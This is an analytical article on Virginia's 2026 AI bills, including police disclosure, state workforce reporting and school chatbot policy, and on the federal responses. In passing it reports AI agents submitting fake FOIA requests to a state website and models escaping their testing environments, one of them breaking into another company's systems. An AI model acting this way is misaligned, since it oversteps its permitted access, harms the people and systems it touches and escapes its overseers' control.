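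HB 1294, from Del. Nadarius Clark, a Democrat, would have required police to disclose in their reports any use of "covered artificial intelligence" in an investigation. According to VPAP's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tools; covered artificial intelligence, disclosure of use* (2026), police would have had to send the report to the prosecutor when they made an arrest or issued a summons, and the person under investigation could also have seen it.

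Suppose a detective runs a frame from a shop's security camera through a face-matching program and gets a name. The detective shows that person's photo to a witness, who identifies the person as the robber. The police report might mention only the witness. A defense lawyer who knew about the program could ask how often it makes mistakes and whether the police stopped looking for other suspects after the match. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors must give the defense evidence that helps its case, but a prosecutor who doesn't know about the program may not think to look for such evidence.

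A 2022 Virginia law already limits how police can use facial recognition and required the State Police to write a model policy on it. The state's existing AI laws also limit automated systems in parts of the criminal justice system, according to *Virginia lawmakers weigh AI oversight bills* (Guerra, 2026). HB 1294 would have gone further by requiring that defendants be told about the use of AI in their cases.

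The House technology committee continued the bill to 2027 by voice vote on 2 February. VPAP records only this postponement and gives no reason for it, but Cardinal News counted the bill among those the House had killed, and VPM News listed it among the session's failures.

The executive order is a weak explanation for what happened to HB 1294. The bill set rules for what police put in their reports and did not require AI companies to disclose anything or do anything else. The committee might have had better reason to worry about the definition of "covered" AI. A broad definition would have made officers report routine software such as automatic transcription, while a narrow one could have missed the tools most likely to lead to a wrongful arrest.

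HB 1170 would have required the Department of Criminal Justice Services to write a model policy on police use of AI by 1 October 2026, according to a summary in the Joint Commission on Technology and Science handouts. The State Police and every local police and sheriff's department would then have had until 1 January 2027 to adopt a written policy at least as strict and post it online.

If the bill had taken effect in July, the department would have had only about three months to write the model policy, and local agencies another three to adapt it. A small sheriff's office would probably have copied the model word for word, but residents would still have been able to learn what rules their deputies were supposed to follow.

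The bill, as summarized, did not forbid any particular use of AI. A department could have kept all its software as long as its policy met the state's minimum requirements. The bill's strength therefore depended on those requirements, which nobody had written yet.

Legislators sent HB 1170 to JCOTS, which planned only a short "resource brief" on it. The JCOTS handouts give no reason for the bill's failure. The deadlines and the extra work for local departments are at least as plausible an explanation as Hayes's test on broadband money. That test does not explain the failure well, because the bill regulated only law enforcement agencies.

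The House also killed a bill on the accreditation of forensic laboratories before crossover, Cardinal News reported, again without giving a reason. Accreditation means an outside body checks a laboratory's methods, equipment and staff. It matters for AI because laboratories increasingly rely on software to interpret evidence, such as DNA samples containing material from several people. A jury cannot easily judge such software, so an outside check can be valuable. The Commerce Department would also have been unlikely to target a rule for crime laboratories.

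### Counting the state jobs that AI changed

Del. Michael Feggans, a Democrat from Virginia Beach, sponsored HB 310, the Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Act, which would have made each state agency report AI's effects on the state's workforce to the Department of Human Resource Management. The original bill required quarterly reports, according to VPAP's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Act* (2026).

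Starting in 2028, agencies would have counted each year the jobs they had eliminated, left vacant, altered or created because of AI, according to WVTF's *Virginia legislators consider tracking how AI affects jobs at state agencies* (2026). This schedule may reflect the substitute that the House technology committee proposed on 2 February. An agency that reported 10 or more effects would have had six months to submit a plan identifying the positions at risk and explaining how it would retrain or reassign the employees.

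Feggans told a subcommittee that the bill would let Virginia "embrace the promise of AI" while making large effects on the workforce visible. He said it fit with state laws that already gave laid-off employees some protection and access to retraining. Those laws provided no early warning. An agency that knew in 2028 that software was taking over its data entry could start retraining clerks before it had to lay them off.

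The count would have been hard to do accurately. If an agency had bought a program to sort applications and later left a clerk's job vacant, its managers could have attributed the vacancy to AI or to a tight budget. They would have had some incentive to choose the budget, because agencies reporting fewer than 10 effects didn't have to write a plan. The threshold was also the same for agencies of every size, so a small board could have lost half its staff without reaching a total that a department with thousands of employees could reach easily.

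Even so, HB 310 would have given the legislature information it lacked, and it would have been odd for the Trump administration to punish Virginia for it. The bill applied only to state agencies. Feggans said he had taken the idea from a bill in Congress by Sen. Mark Warner that would make federal agencies and major companies report layoffs due to AI. Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supports Warner's bill. The White House framework, reproduced in the Joint Commission on Technology and Science handouts, also asks Congress to expand federal research on how AI is changing the tasks that workers do.

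Hayes's committee sent HB 310 to the House Appropriations Committee in a party-line vote on 2 February, the same day it postponed Clark's bill. The Appropriations Committee never acted on HB 310. LegiScan's page for the Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Workforce Impact Act* (2026) lists it as "Left in Committee" on 18 February, the day after crossover.

This history suggests that HB 310 failed more because of its cost than because of the executive order. If Hayes and his colleagues had thought that the bill threatened the broadband funds, they could have stopped it themselves. It failed in the Appropriations Committee, which handles the budget, as the House bill on AI developers' disclosures had a week earlier. Every agency would have needed staff time to collect the figures, and the human resources department would have had to compile them. But the committee recorded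 no reason, and Republican opposition shows that some members disliked the bill for other reasons.

### From a classroom ban to guidance

HB 1186, from Del. Sam Rasoul, a Democrat from Roanoke, was originally one of the strictest AI bills of the session. It would have required every local school board to adopt a policy restricting chatbots in teaching. Schools could not have required, encouraged or permitted students to use chatbots for schoolwork, according to Guerra.

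The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget expected the bill to cost the state nothing but could not estimate the cost to local school boards, which would have had to write and enforce the policies.

The ban would have been hard to enforce, since schools cannot see what students do on their phones at home. Read literally, it would also have stopped teachers from asking a class to find the mistakes in a chatbot's essay. But a clear ban is easier for students to understand than rules that vary by classroom, and it would have kept schools from building lessons around products whose effects on learning they did not know.

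The measure that became law asks the Virginia Department of Education to collect data on AI use and develop guidance for schools. Rasoul told WVTF in May that the measure fell far short of the mandate he had wanted. He still considered AI and technology in classrooms "among the top immediate threats to our education system".

Rasoul also said, "Our goal with this bill is not to encroach on the EO", meaning Trump's executive order. The remark is striking because public schools were about as far from the order's targets as an AI bill could get. Even the original ban would have restricted how schools used chatbots, not how companies built them. A company might have lost customers, but a state can decide what its schools use. The remark shows that the order influenced how Rasoul presented the bill, but not that it was the reason for dropping the ban, which school boards and teachers had their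 own reasons to dislike.

Sen. Stella Pekarsky's SB 394 would have had the Virginia Board of Education write guidance that local school boards had to use when drafting their AI policies. Pekarsky told VPM News that she wanted to protect students' data and keep companies from buying it, without stifling innovation.

The two sponsors' original plans therefore differed widely, and Rasoul's final measure was closer to Pekarsky's plan than to his original one. The main remaining difference was that her bill required local boards to turn the guidance into policies. Optional guidance may help districts that don't know where to begin, but it does little for students in districts that don't want to act.

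Pekarsky's bill, SB 394, passed the Senate. On 23 February, Hayes's committee postponed the bill on health insurers and referred SB 394 to the House education committee without taking it up. The referral kept SB 394 alive and moved it away from the committee that was screening AI bills for federal risk. Neither Cardinal News nor WVTF mentioned SB 394 in its account of what had passed by the end of the session.

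### A college study, an advisory board and a consumer office

HJ 32, from Del. Amy Laufer, a Democrat from Charlottesville, directs JLARC, the General Assembly's oversight body, to study the AI policies of Virginia's colleges and universities. The House agreed to it 97 to 0 on 11 February, according to VPAP's *Higher educational institutions; JLARC to study artificial intelligence use policies* (2026), and the Senate agreed unanimously on 3 March.

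JLARC must judge each policy on how it handles academic integrity, data privacy, access, transparency and faculty autonomy. It must then write a model policy and recommend tools and teaching materials for a statewide collection. Laufer told VPM that students would have to use AI at work and would want to know their colleges' rules, according to All Virginia News' *JLARC Ordered to Study AI Policies Across Virginia's Colleges and Universities* (2026).

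Some of JLARC's criteria may conflict. The University of Virginia lets instructors make many decisions about AI, as long as they explain in the syllabus what students may do. This respects professors' autonomy, but a student may face different rules in each course. A uniform policy would be clearer but would suit some subjects badly, since a programming course and a poetry seminar have different reasons to allow or forbid a chatbot.

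Unequal access to AI tools is another problem, and a model policy alone cannot solve it. Andy Pennock, a public policy professor who co-chaired the university's 2023 task force on AI, worries that rich universities will buy advanced tools that community colleges cannot afford. Leo Lo, the university's dean of libraries, said there was still little evidence about which ways of using AI in class help students learn, All Virginia News reported. JLARC may therefore find it easier to compare the colleges' rules than to determine which ones work.

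Legislators also gave JLARC an extra year to complete its meetings, moving the deadline from 30 November 2026 to 30 November 2027, according to the Virginia General Assembly text. JLARC must submit a summary of its findings by the first day of the 2028 session. Any law based on the study would probably take effect in July 2028 at the earliest, though colleges could adopt the model policy sooner.

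Two other measures passed unanimously, according to Cardinal News. One created an AI safety advisory board under VITA, the state's technology agency. The other expanded the duties of the Division of Consumer Counsel, the attorney general's consumer protection office, to include programs against AI fraud and abuse.

An advisory board can only recommend rules, so companies had little to fear from it. Its value will depend on whether its members know enough to challenge VITA and whether VITA takes their advice.

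The consumer measure could affect people more directly. For example, a state program could warn older residents about criminals who use AI to imitate a grandchild's voice and ask for money. The state could do this without a new rule for AI companies because fraud was already illegal. The measure also fit the administration's priorities. In its framework, the White House asks Congress to strengthen efforts against AI impersonation scams that target vulnerable people such as seniors.

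### How many AI measures became law

Press accounts differ on how many AI measures Virginia enacted. In May, WVTF described Rasoul's measure as the "one AI-related law" to get through the session, while Cardinal News reported "a few" bills.

A count of one is too low. There were at least three acts, counting Rasoul's law and the two identical acts that put the study of independent verification organizations into law. The study appears in the Virginia General Assembly's collection of the year's uncodified acts, which do not change the state's permanent code.

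The advisory board and the consumer measure probably bring the total to five. Cardinal News reported that both had passed but did not say what Spanberger did with them. A veto is unlikely because the votes were unanimous. The total would be six if Pekarsky's school bill also passed, which is possible because Virginia sometimes enacts both bills in a pair, as it did with the verification study.

The five acts contain four different policies because the two verification laws have the same text. HJ 32 is a joint resolution, which both chambers adopt and the governor does not sign, so it does not count as a law. HB 481 is a law, but its requirement that a doctor review certain insurance denials applies whether or not the insurer used AI. None of the five acts puts a direct duty on companies that develop or sell AI.

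### What the successful measures had in common

The measures on the government's own use of AI, together with the consumer measure, differ most clearly in who would have had to do the work:

| Measure | Main task | Who would do it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 1294 | Disclose AI use in police reports | Police investigators | Continued to 2027 |
| HB 1170 | Adopt and publish AI policies | Every police and sheriff's department | Sent to JCOTS |
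| HB 310 | Report AI's effects on jobs and plan retraining | Every state agency | Left in House Appropriations |
| HB 1186 as introduced | Keep chatbots out of schoolwork | Every local school board | Replaced with a weaker measure |
| Rasoul's final measure | Collect data and write guidance | Department of Education | Became law |
| HJ 32 | Study college policies and write a model | JLARC | Adopted |
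| Advisory board | Advise on AI safety | A board under VITA | Passed unanimously |
| Consumer measure | Run programs against AI fraud and abuse | Division of Consumer Counsel | Passed unanimously |

Each successful measure gave a task to one state body. The failed bills in the table, and Rasoul's original ban, would have put continuing duties on many agencies or local governments and made them change how they worked. Pekarsky's school bill was in between, because a state board would have written the guidance but every local board would have had to use it.

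Cost explains less. HB 310 is the only bill in the table that stopped in a budget committee. The state expected Rasoul's ban to cost it nothing, but legislators replaced it with a measure that gives a state department more work. Local costs may have mattered more, since a school board or sheriff cannot count on the state to pay for a new duty.

The risk to the broadband money explains even less about why these bills failed. None of the failed bills in the table bound a private company, and an official who wanted to protect the AI industry would have had no more reason to attack HB 310 than to attack the advisory board. Legislators often prefer a study to a mandate, and they could have done so here without Trump's order. The reviewers may still have treated almost any binding AI rule as risky, as they seem to have done with Hayes's bill on ticket sales.

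### JLARC's review of AI in state government

Virginia's oversight of AI came under criticism later in the year. JLARC had ordered a broad review on 16 December 2025, five days after Trump signed his order. The study resolution, JLARC's *Artificial Intelligence in the Commonwealth* (2025), does not mention Trump's order. JLARC told staff to find out how agencies and universities were using AI, whether employees had the right skills, and whether state policies allowed innovation while protecting the public. Staff also had to suggest a lasting system of oversight, review other states' AI laws and identify private uses of AI that Virginia might need to regulate.

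Under a 2024 executive order from Youngkin, VITA issued standards for AI. It also kept a registry of state agencies' AI systems. The order also created a task force to recommend standards and advise on pilot projects, according to *VITA Update 2025*, a JLARC presentation by Sarte, Jansson and Lesemann (2025). But the registry had gaps that raised concerns about transparency, and agencies were increasingly frustrated with it, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia’s artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025).

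In May, JLARC staff told legislators that they would interview experts and examine what other states had done, according to WTVR's *Virginia lawmakers study AI risks and potential new regulations* (2026). The staff also had a legal right to any information that state agencies held, while outside researchers would have had to rely on what agencies chose to publish.

JLARC presented its findings on 13 October. Scott (2026) reported in *JLARC*, a summary of a Richmond Times-Dispatch story, that state government was "falling short" in preparing to use AI's benefits while guarding against its misuse. Mirshahi (2026) applied the same phrase to VITA, the state's IT agency, in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*, and reported that the state had unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk.

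The lack of guidance matters because state agencies use AI for very different purposes. A program that summarizes meetings can make a mistake without much harm, but a mistake by one that helps decide who gets food benefits can leave a family without groceries. If VITA does not tell agencies how to distinguish between these uses, some may delay harmless tools for months while others start using dangerous ones with little testing.

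JLARC suggested that one promising use of AI could be reducing errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food benefit that Virginia administers. Under a 2025 federal law, states with high error rates will generally have to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027, so better checking could save Virginia a lot of money. But software that wrongly flags a family's income could delay or reduce its benefits, so someone would need to check those cases.

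According to Palmer (2026) in *JLARC report*, the remedy is risk-based criteria and timely updates. Dickens (2026) writes in *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI’s use within state government* that JLARC wanted more expertise to oversee agencies and to help write AI laws.

Keeping the rules current may be harder than writing them. VITA published a version of its policy on agencies' use of AI in June, only four months before JLARC's criticism. According to VITA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Utilization Policy* (2026), updates go through the state's regulatory process for guidance documents, which normally includes a 30-day public comment period. This process gives people a chance to catch mistakes, but it also prevents VITA from changing the policy quickly when a new kind of AI product appears.

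VITA also has limited staff for the job. Its chief information officer, Michael Watson, told the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) in May that about 350 people worked there and that AI was one of its three priorities, according to the commission's handouts. The staff serve 65 executive agencies and handle cybersecurity, computer networks and state technology contracts. JLARC's findings add to doubts that VITA could also have licensed AI verifiers, as Hayes first proposed.

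The criticism also makes the failure of the bills on government AI look more serious. HB 1170 would have required written rules for police, and HB 310 would have shown where AI was changing state jobs. Neither would have fixed VITA's guidance, but Virginia could have started on both without waiting for the federal government to decide which state rules for private companies it would tolerate.

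## Preparations to legislate in 2027

In February 2026 Gov. Abigail Spanberger's staff were helping to screen AI bills for risks to Virginia's broadband money. In September she wrote in an executive order that "states must do more" about AI. In October Del. Cliff Hayes, whose House technology committee had stopped many of the bills, said Virginia would regulate AI in 2027. The Commerce Department still had not named any onerous state laws, and Virginia was waiting for its leftover BEAD money.

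### Spanberger's AI task force

Governor Spanberger issued *Executive Order 22* (2026), which covers data centers and AI, on 18 September. Its AI section created a "rapid-response" task force to deal with risks "being foisted on Virginians by AI technology companies". This was harsh language from a governor whose office had told VPM News in February that AI bills should fit her plan to make Virginia the best state for business.

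She complained that companies had built AI into devices and software in ways people could not control or avoid, and that developers had used people's data without permission, including health information and images of children. She warned about job losses and cited companies' own reports that foreign actors had tried to use AI to build biological weapons and that some models had escaped their developers' control and broken laws. She blamed the federal government for not requiring safer development. She did not give the broadband money as a reason.

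The Chief Transformation Officer, the Counsel to the Governor and the Secretary of Administration lead the task force, according to the text quoted by lowkell (2026) in *VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Lays Out "New Nation-Leading Standards and Initiatives"*, a post on the blog Blue Virginia. The Chief Transformation Officer coordinates the work with help from a new AI Policy Planning Unit. All three work for the governor, so the task force can draft a bill but will need a legislator to introduce it.

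The task force is supposed to develop policies and legislation on job displacement, data privacy and cybersecurity, as Gatz (2026) reported in *Spanberger Unveils Sweeping Virginia Data Center Rules, AI Task Force*. Only some of the bills that failed in 2026 cover these subjects. HB 310, on state jobs that AI changed, and SB 85, on moving data between AI services, fit well, but the bills on insurance denials and political ads do not. Chatbots for children fit only partly, but JCOTS had already studied them and recommended a law.

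An earlier Virginia AI task force, under Glenn Youngkin, published its strategy on 14 January 2026, three days before he left office. According to the Virginia IT Agency's *Commonwealth AI Strategy Report published by AI Task Force* (2026), the strategy concentrated on education, workforce development, energy infrastructure, a legal framework and the use of AI in state government. The task force's main aim was to help Virginia benefit from AI, rather than to protect people from it as Spanberger told her group to do.

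### What Spanberger can do without the legislature

Executive Order 22, like Trump's order, can only direct the executive's own officials. Spanberger can set policy for state agencies, but she needs a statute to impose new duties on chatbot companies, fine them for violations or give parents a new right to sue. For example, she could probably tell agencies not to buy a chatbot that lacks a crisis protocol, but she could not use an executive order to stop the company from offering it to teenagers.

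She used her powers over agencies again on 23 October, when she issued Executive Directive 6. According to the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026), she told the Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security to write a statewide plan to prevent and respond to cyberattacks. She also ordered the creation of a "Cyber Consortium" to improve coordination among state agencies, emergency managers, universities and companies. An independent review will look for weaknesses in the state's data systems, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia orders plans to address artificial intelligence cyber threats* (2026).

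The directive also requires the AI task force and the public safety secretary to hold regular briefings with leading AI companies, researchers and regulators. Virginia will work with universities and other states to assess the risks of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to develop more capable AI systems.

One reason for the directive was an incident on a Virginia Department of Education website, where Anthropic's AI agents submitted fake requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Anthropic had disclosed that some of its agents took unintended actions on government websites. Spanberger said she understood that the agents had not reached any sensitive information but was still worried about what might come next.

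The governor's agencies can make their websites harder to misuse, and the review may find other weak points. But she learned of this incident after the company disclosed it, and an order to state officials cannot require companies to report the next one. The briefings are also voluntary for companies. Both 2026 chatbot bills would have required reports of certain harmful incidents, but not of this kind.

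The task force and the cybersecurity plan put little broadband money at risk because they impose no duties on AI companies. Spanberger was much tougher on data centers. She wants to ban nondisclosure agreements for commercial projects and require local permits for centers larger than 25 megawatts, Gatz reported. These rules would restrict private companies, but Trump's order and the White House framework proposed leaving much of data center regulation to the states. Some of the data center plan needs the General Assembly's approval in 2027, so it will compete with AI bills for legislators' time.

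### Her letter to Congress

Within days of issuing Executive Order 22, Spanberger wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress: House Speaker Mike Johnson, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, and the Democratic leaders Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer. She warned of harm to privacy, employment and natural resources without new federal "guardrails", according to the press release reprinted by lowkell (2026) in *In New Letter, VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Urges Congress to Act*. Until Congress acted, she wrote, states were leading "within their more limited areas of jurisdiction", and she cited the data center plan and the task force as examples.

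*Virginia Governor Spanberger Urges Congress to Set National AI Guardrails* (2026), an article based on material from her office, quotes her saying there are "elements that have to happen on a national level". She told the radio station WTOP that Congress should "create rules of the road" for AI, and compared AI to the defense, space and airline industries, which have long been regulated.

The airline comparison supports her case for federal action but fits poorly with her wish for states to do more. Federal law largely determines how safe an aircraft must be, and Virginia cannot set its own standard for planes that land in Richmond. If Congress regulated AI the same way, it could block many of the bills Virginia considered in 2026.

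Spanberger presumably wanted a federal law that left states more room to legislate. Such a law can set a minimum and let states add stronger protections, or it can set a single standard that states must follow. Her quoted remarks do not make clear which she would accept. Trump had also called for a national framework, but mainly to limit the burden on companies, while she wanted to hold them accountable.

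### Why Hayes may have changed his mind

Kutner (2026) reported in *Delegate* that Hayes made his commitment on 13 October, the day JLARC presented its critical review of AI in state government. According to Dickens, several legislators from Southwest Virginia also expected the General Assembly to act on AI in 2027. Their region has a lot to gain from better internet and cellular coverage, but the threat to the BEAD money evidently did not make them rule out legislation.

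Some of Hayes's reasons for waiting had weakened by October. He had wanted to learn from other states, and many of them had since enacted chatbot laws. With the JCOTS and JLARC studies finished, a sponsor in 2027 could also start with much better evidence than Maldonado or Durant had in January 2026.

The risk to Virginia's broadband funding had changed less, and legislators will probably have to vote on the next AI bills before they know whether the state will get the money.

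If Hayes applies his BEAD test as strictly as he did in February, it could stop almost any bill that imposes duties on companies. His promise makes most sense if he has become more willing to take the risk, or if he expects to pass bills that the White House has less reason to oppose. Child safety bills would be an obvious choice because the order exempts child safety.

The 2027 session is due to open on 13 January. Sessions in odd-numbered years usually last 46 days, two weeks less than the 2026 session, so sponsors will have less time to fix a weak bill. Committees can still kill a bill or turn it into a study, but they will not be able to postpone it to the next year as they did with SB 796 and SB 586.

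Legislators could technically still take up those two bills, along with Maldonado's HB 635 and Favola's SB 269, after the 2026 session. Unless the committee acted on them by its November deadline, the sponsors will have to file new bills. Losing the chatbot bills may not matter much, because JCOTS's recommendations differ from both. A new bill could use the commission's plan for safer default settings without keeping Durant's pop-ups every half hour or Maldonado's near-ban on companion chatbots for minors.

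Maldonado, Durant and Salim do not appear to have announced new AI bills by early December. Salim told Cardinal News in the spring that he thought his bills would eventually pass, but that he was frustrated with the pace. "We're going at a walking pace," he said, "whereas the industry is going 120 miles an hour."

### Federal bills on chatbots and privacy

Congress could change which AI laws Virginia can pass or needs to pass. A federal law can expressly override state laws on a subject. If it doesn't address them, courts generally ask whether a company can obey both laws and whether the state law interferes with what Congress was trying to achieve. A stricter state law often survives this test, but it can still lead to years of litigation.

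The GUARD Act (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue) is the federal bill closest to Virginia's chatbot bills. It would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require AI companions to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. It would also make it a crime for companies to knowingly use AI products to solicit minors or give them sexual content. Warner, one of the bill's supporters, announced that the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it unanimously on 30 April. It then needed votes in the full Senate and the House.

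If the GUARD Act passed, Virginia would have little need for another ban on companion chatbots for minors, such as the one in Durant's first draft. Virginia would still have reason to regulate general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which a law limited to companion chatbots might not cover. It could also require crisis messages for adults, as both of its bills would have done.

The federal ban would fit less well with JCOTS's plan, which would let minors use chatbots if romantic features and some human-like behavior were turned off. If Congress defined "companion" broadly, a company that followed Virginia's rules for minors' accounts might still break federal law. Virginia legislators could avoid this conflict by stating that their law does not permit anything that federal law forbids.

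The SECURE Data Act, a House bill introduced on 22 April, would affect a different group of Virginia's proposals. Rep. Morgan Griffith, one of its sponsors, said it would standardize privacy protections and let consumers see, correct and delete their personal data. Companies would have to disclose when they used AI to make important decisions about people, and would need a parent's consent to process the personal data of children under 16.

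The word "standardize" suggests that the bill's sponsors want to replace at least some state privacy rules. Virginians already have these rights under the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act. If Congress displaced that law, Hayes would have to rewrite his first test, which measures AI bills against it. VanValkenburg's SB 85 would also be at risk, because it would have added data-transfer rules to that law.

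The federal age limit could matter too. Maldonado's HB 635 would have required a parent's consent before a company trained a model on messages from anyone under 18. Virginia could extend the federal rule to users aged 16 and 17 if that rule were only a minimum, but probably not if it were the sole national standard.

The disclosure rule might give Virginians something similar to Salim's bill on health insurers, since decisions about medical coverage are important. But the rule would not necessarily help a patient appeal such a decision.

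### Drafts that would block state laws

Other members of Congress wanted to go further and stop states from regulating parts of the AI industry. In April Griffith said Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was drafting a comprehensive bill on AI standards. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had circulated her own draft. Cardinal News reported in early May that nobody had yet introduced a framework bill in either chamber.

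A draft federal bill that became public by early June would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would also extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cybersecurity threats. The preemption would be much shorter than the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, and because it applies to laws on AI development, it could leave states free to regulate many uses of AI.

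Pekarsky's SB 365 would be the Virginia proposal most vulnerable to a ban on state laws about AI development, because it would have required developers of base models to disclose information about those models. Hayes's original licensing plan would be easier to defend because developers could choose not to take part. The ban should not affect most of the bills on police reports, classrooms, insurance denials and political ads, which concerned people and organizations that use AI.

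The chatbot proposals are harder to classify. A rule requiring a company to display a crisis message applies to a product it offers to the public, while a rule against training on children's messages applies to development. JCOTS's proposal to limit how readily chatbots agree with users could be either, since a company might be able to comply by instructing the chatbot or might have to retrain the model. Unless Congress defined "development" carefully, companies and states would argue about this in court.

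Salim's strategy of passing the bills and suing if necessary is plausible against Trump's executive order, but it would be much weaker against a valid act of Congress.

Warner took a different approach in July, proposing a package of bills that would put new federal duties on AI companies. One of them, the Secure AI Development Act, would require secure testing of the most advanced models before release, according to *Warner unveils AI legislative package targeting data centers, worker displacement, and national security* (Belmore, 2026). Warner compared the testing requirement to safety standards for drugs and cars. He also cited an OpenAI model that had escaped its testing environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

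Warner's testing rule would do some of what Hayes wanted from independent verification, but it would be mandatory and cover only the most advanced models. A chatbot app built on an older model could still go untested. Virginia might then have the narrower, more manageable job of checking the many products that federal testers did not examine.

The package also includes the AI AGENT Act, which would require AI agents to act in their users' interests and guarantee them access to competing AI platforms. The access guarantee resembles SB 85's attempt to keep people from being locked into one company's service. A separate bill from Warner and Republican Sen. Ted Budd would have the Labor Department collect data on AI use to show how it affects employment. National figures would be useful to Spanberger's task force, but they might not show which jobs Virginia's own agencies had cut or left vacant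 because of AI, so the state would still need something like HB 310 to track those.
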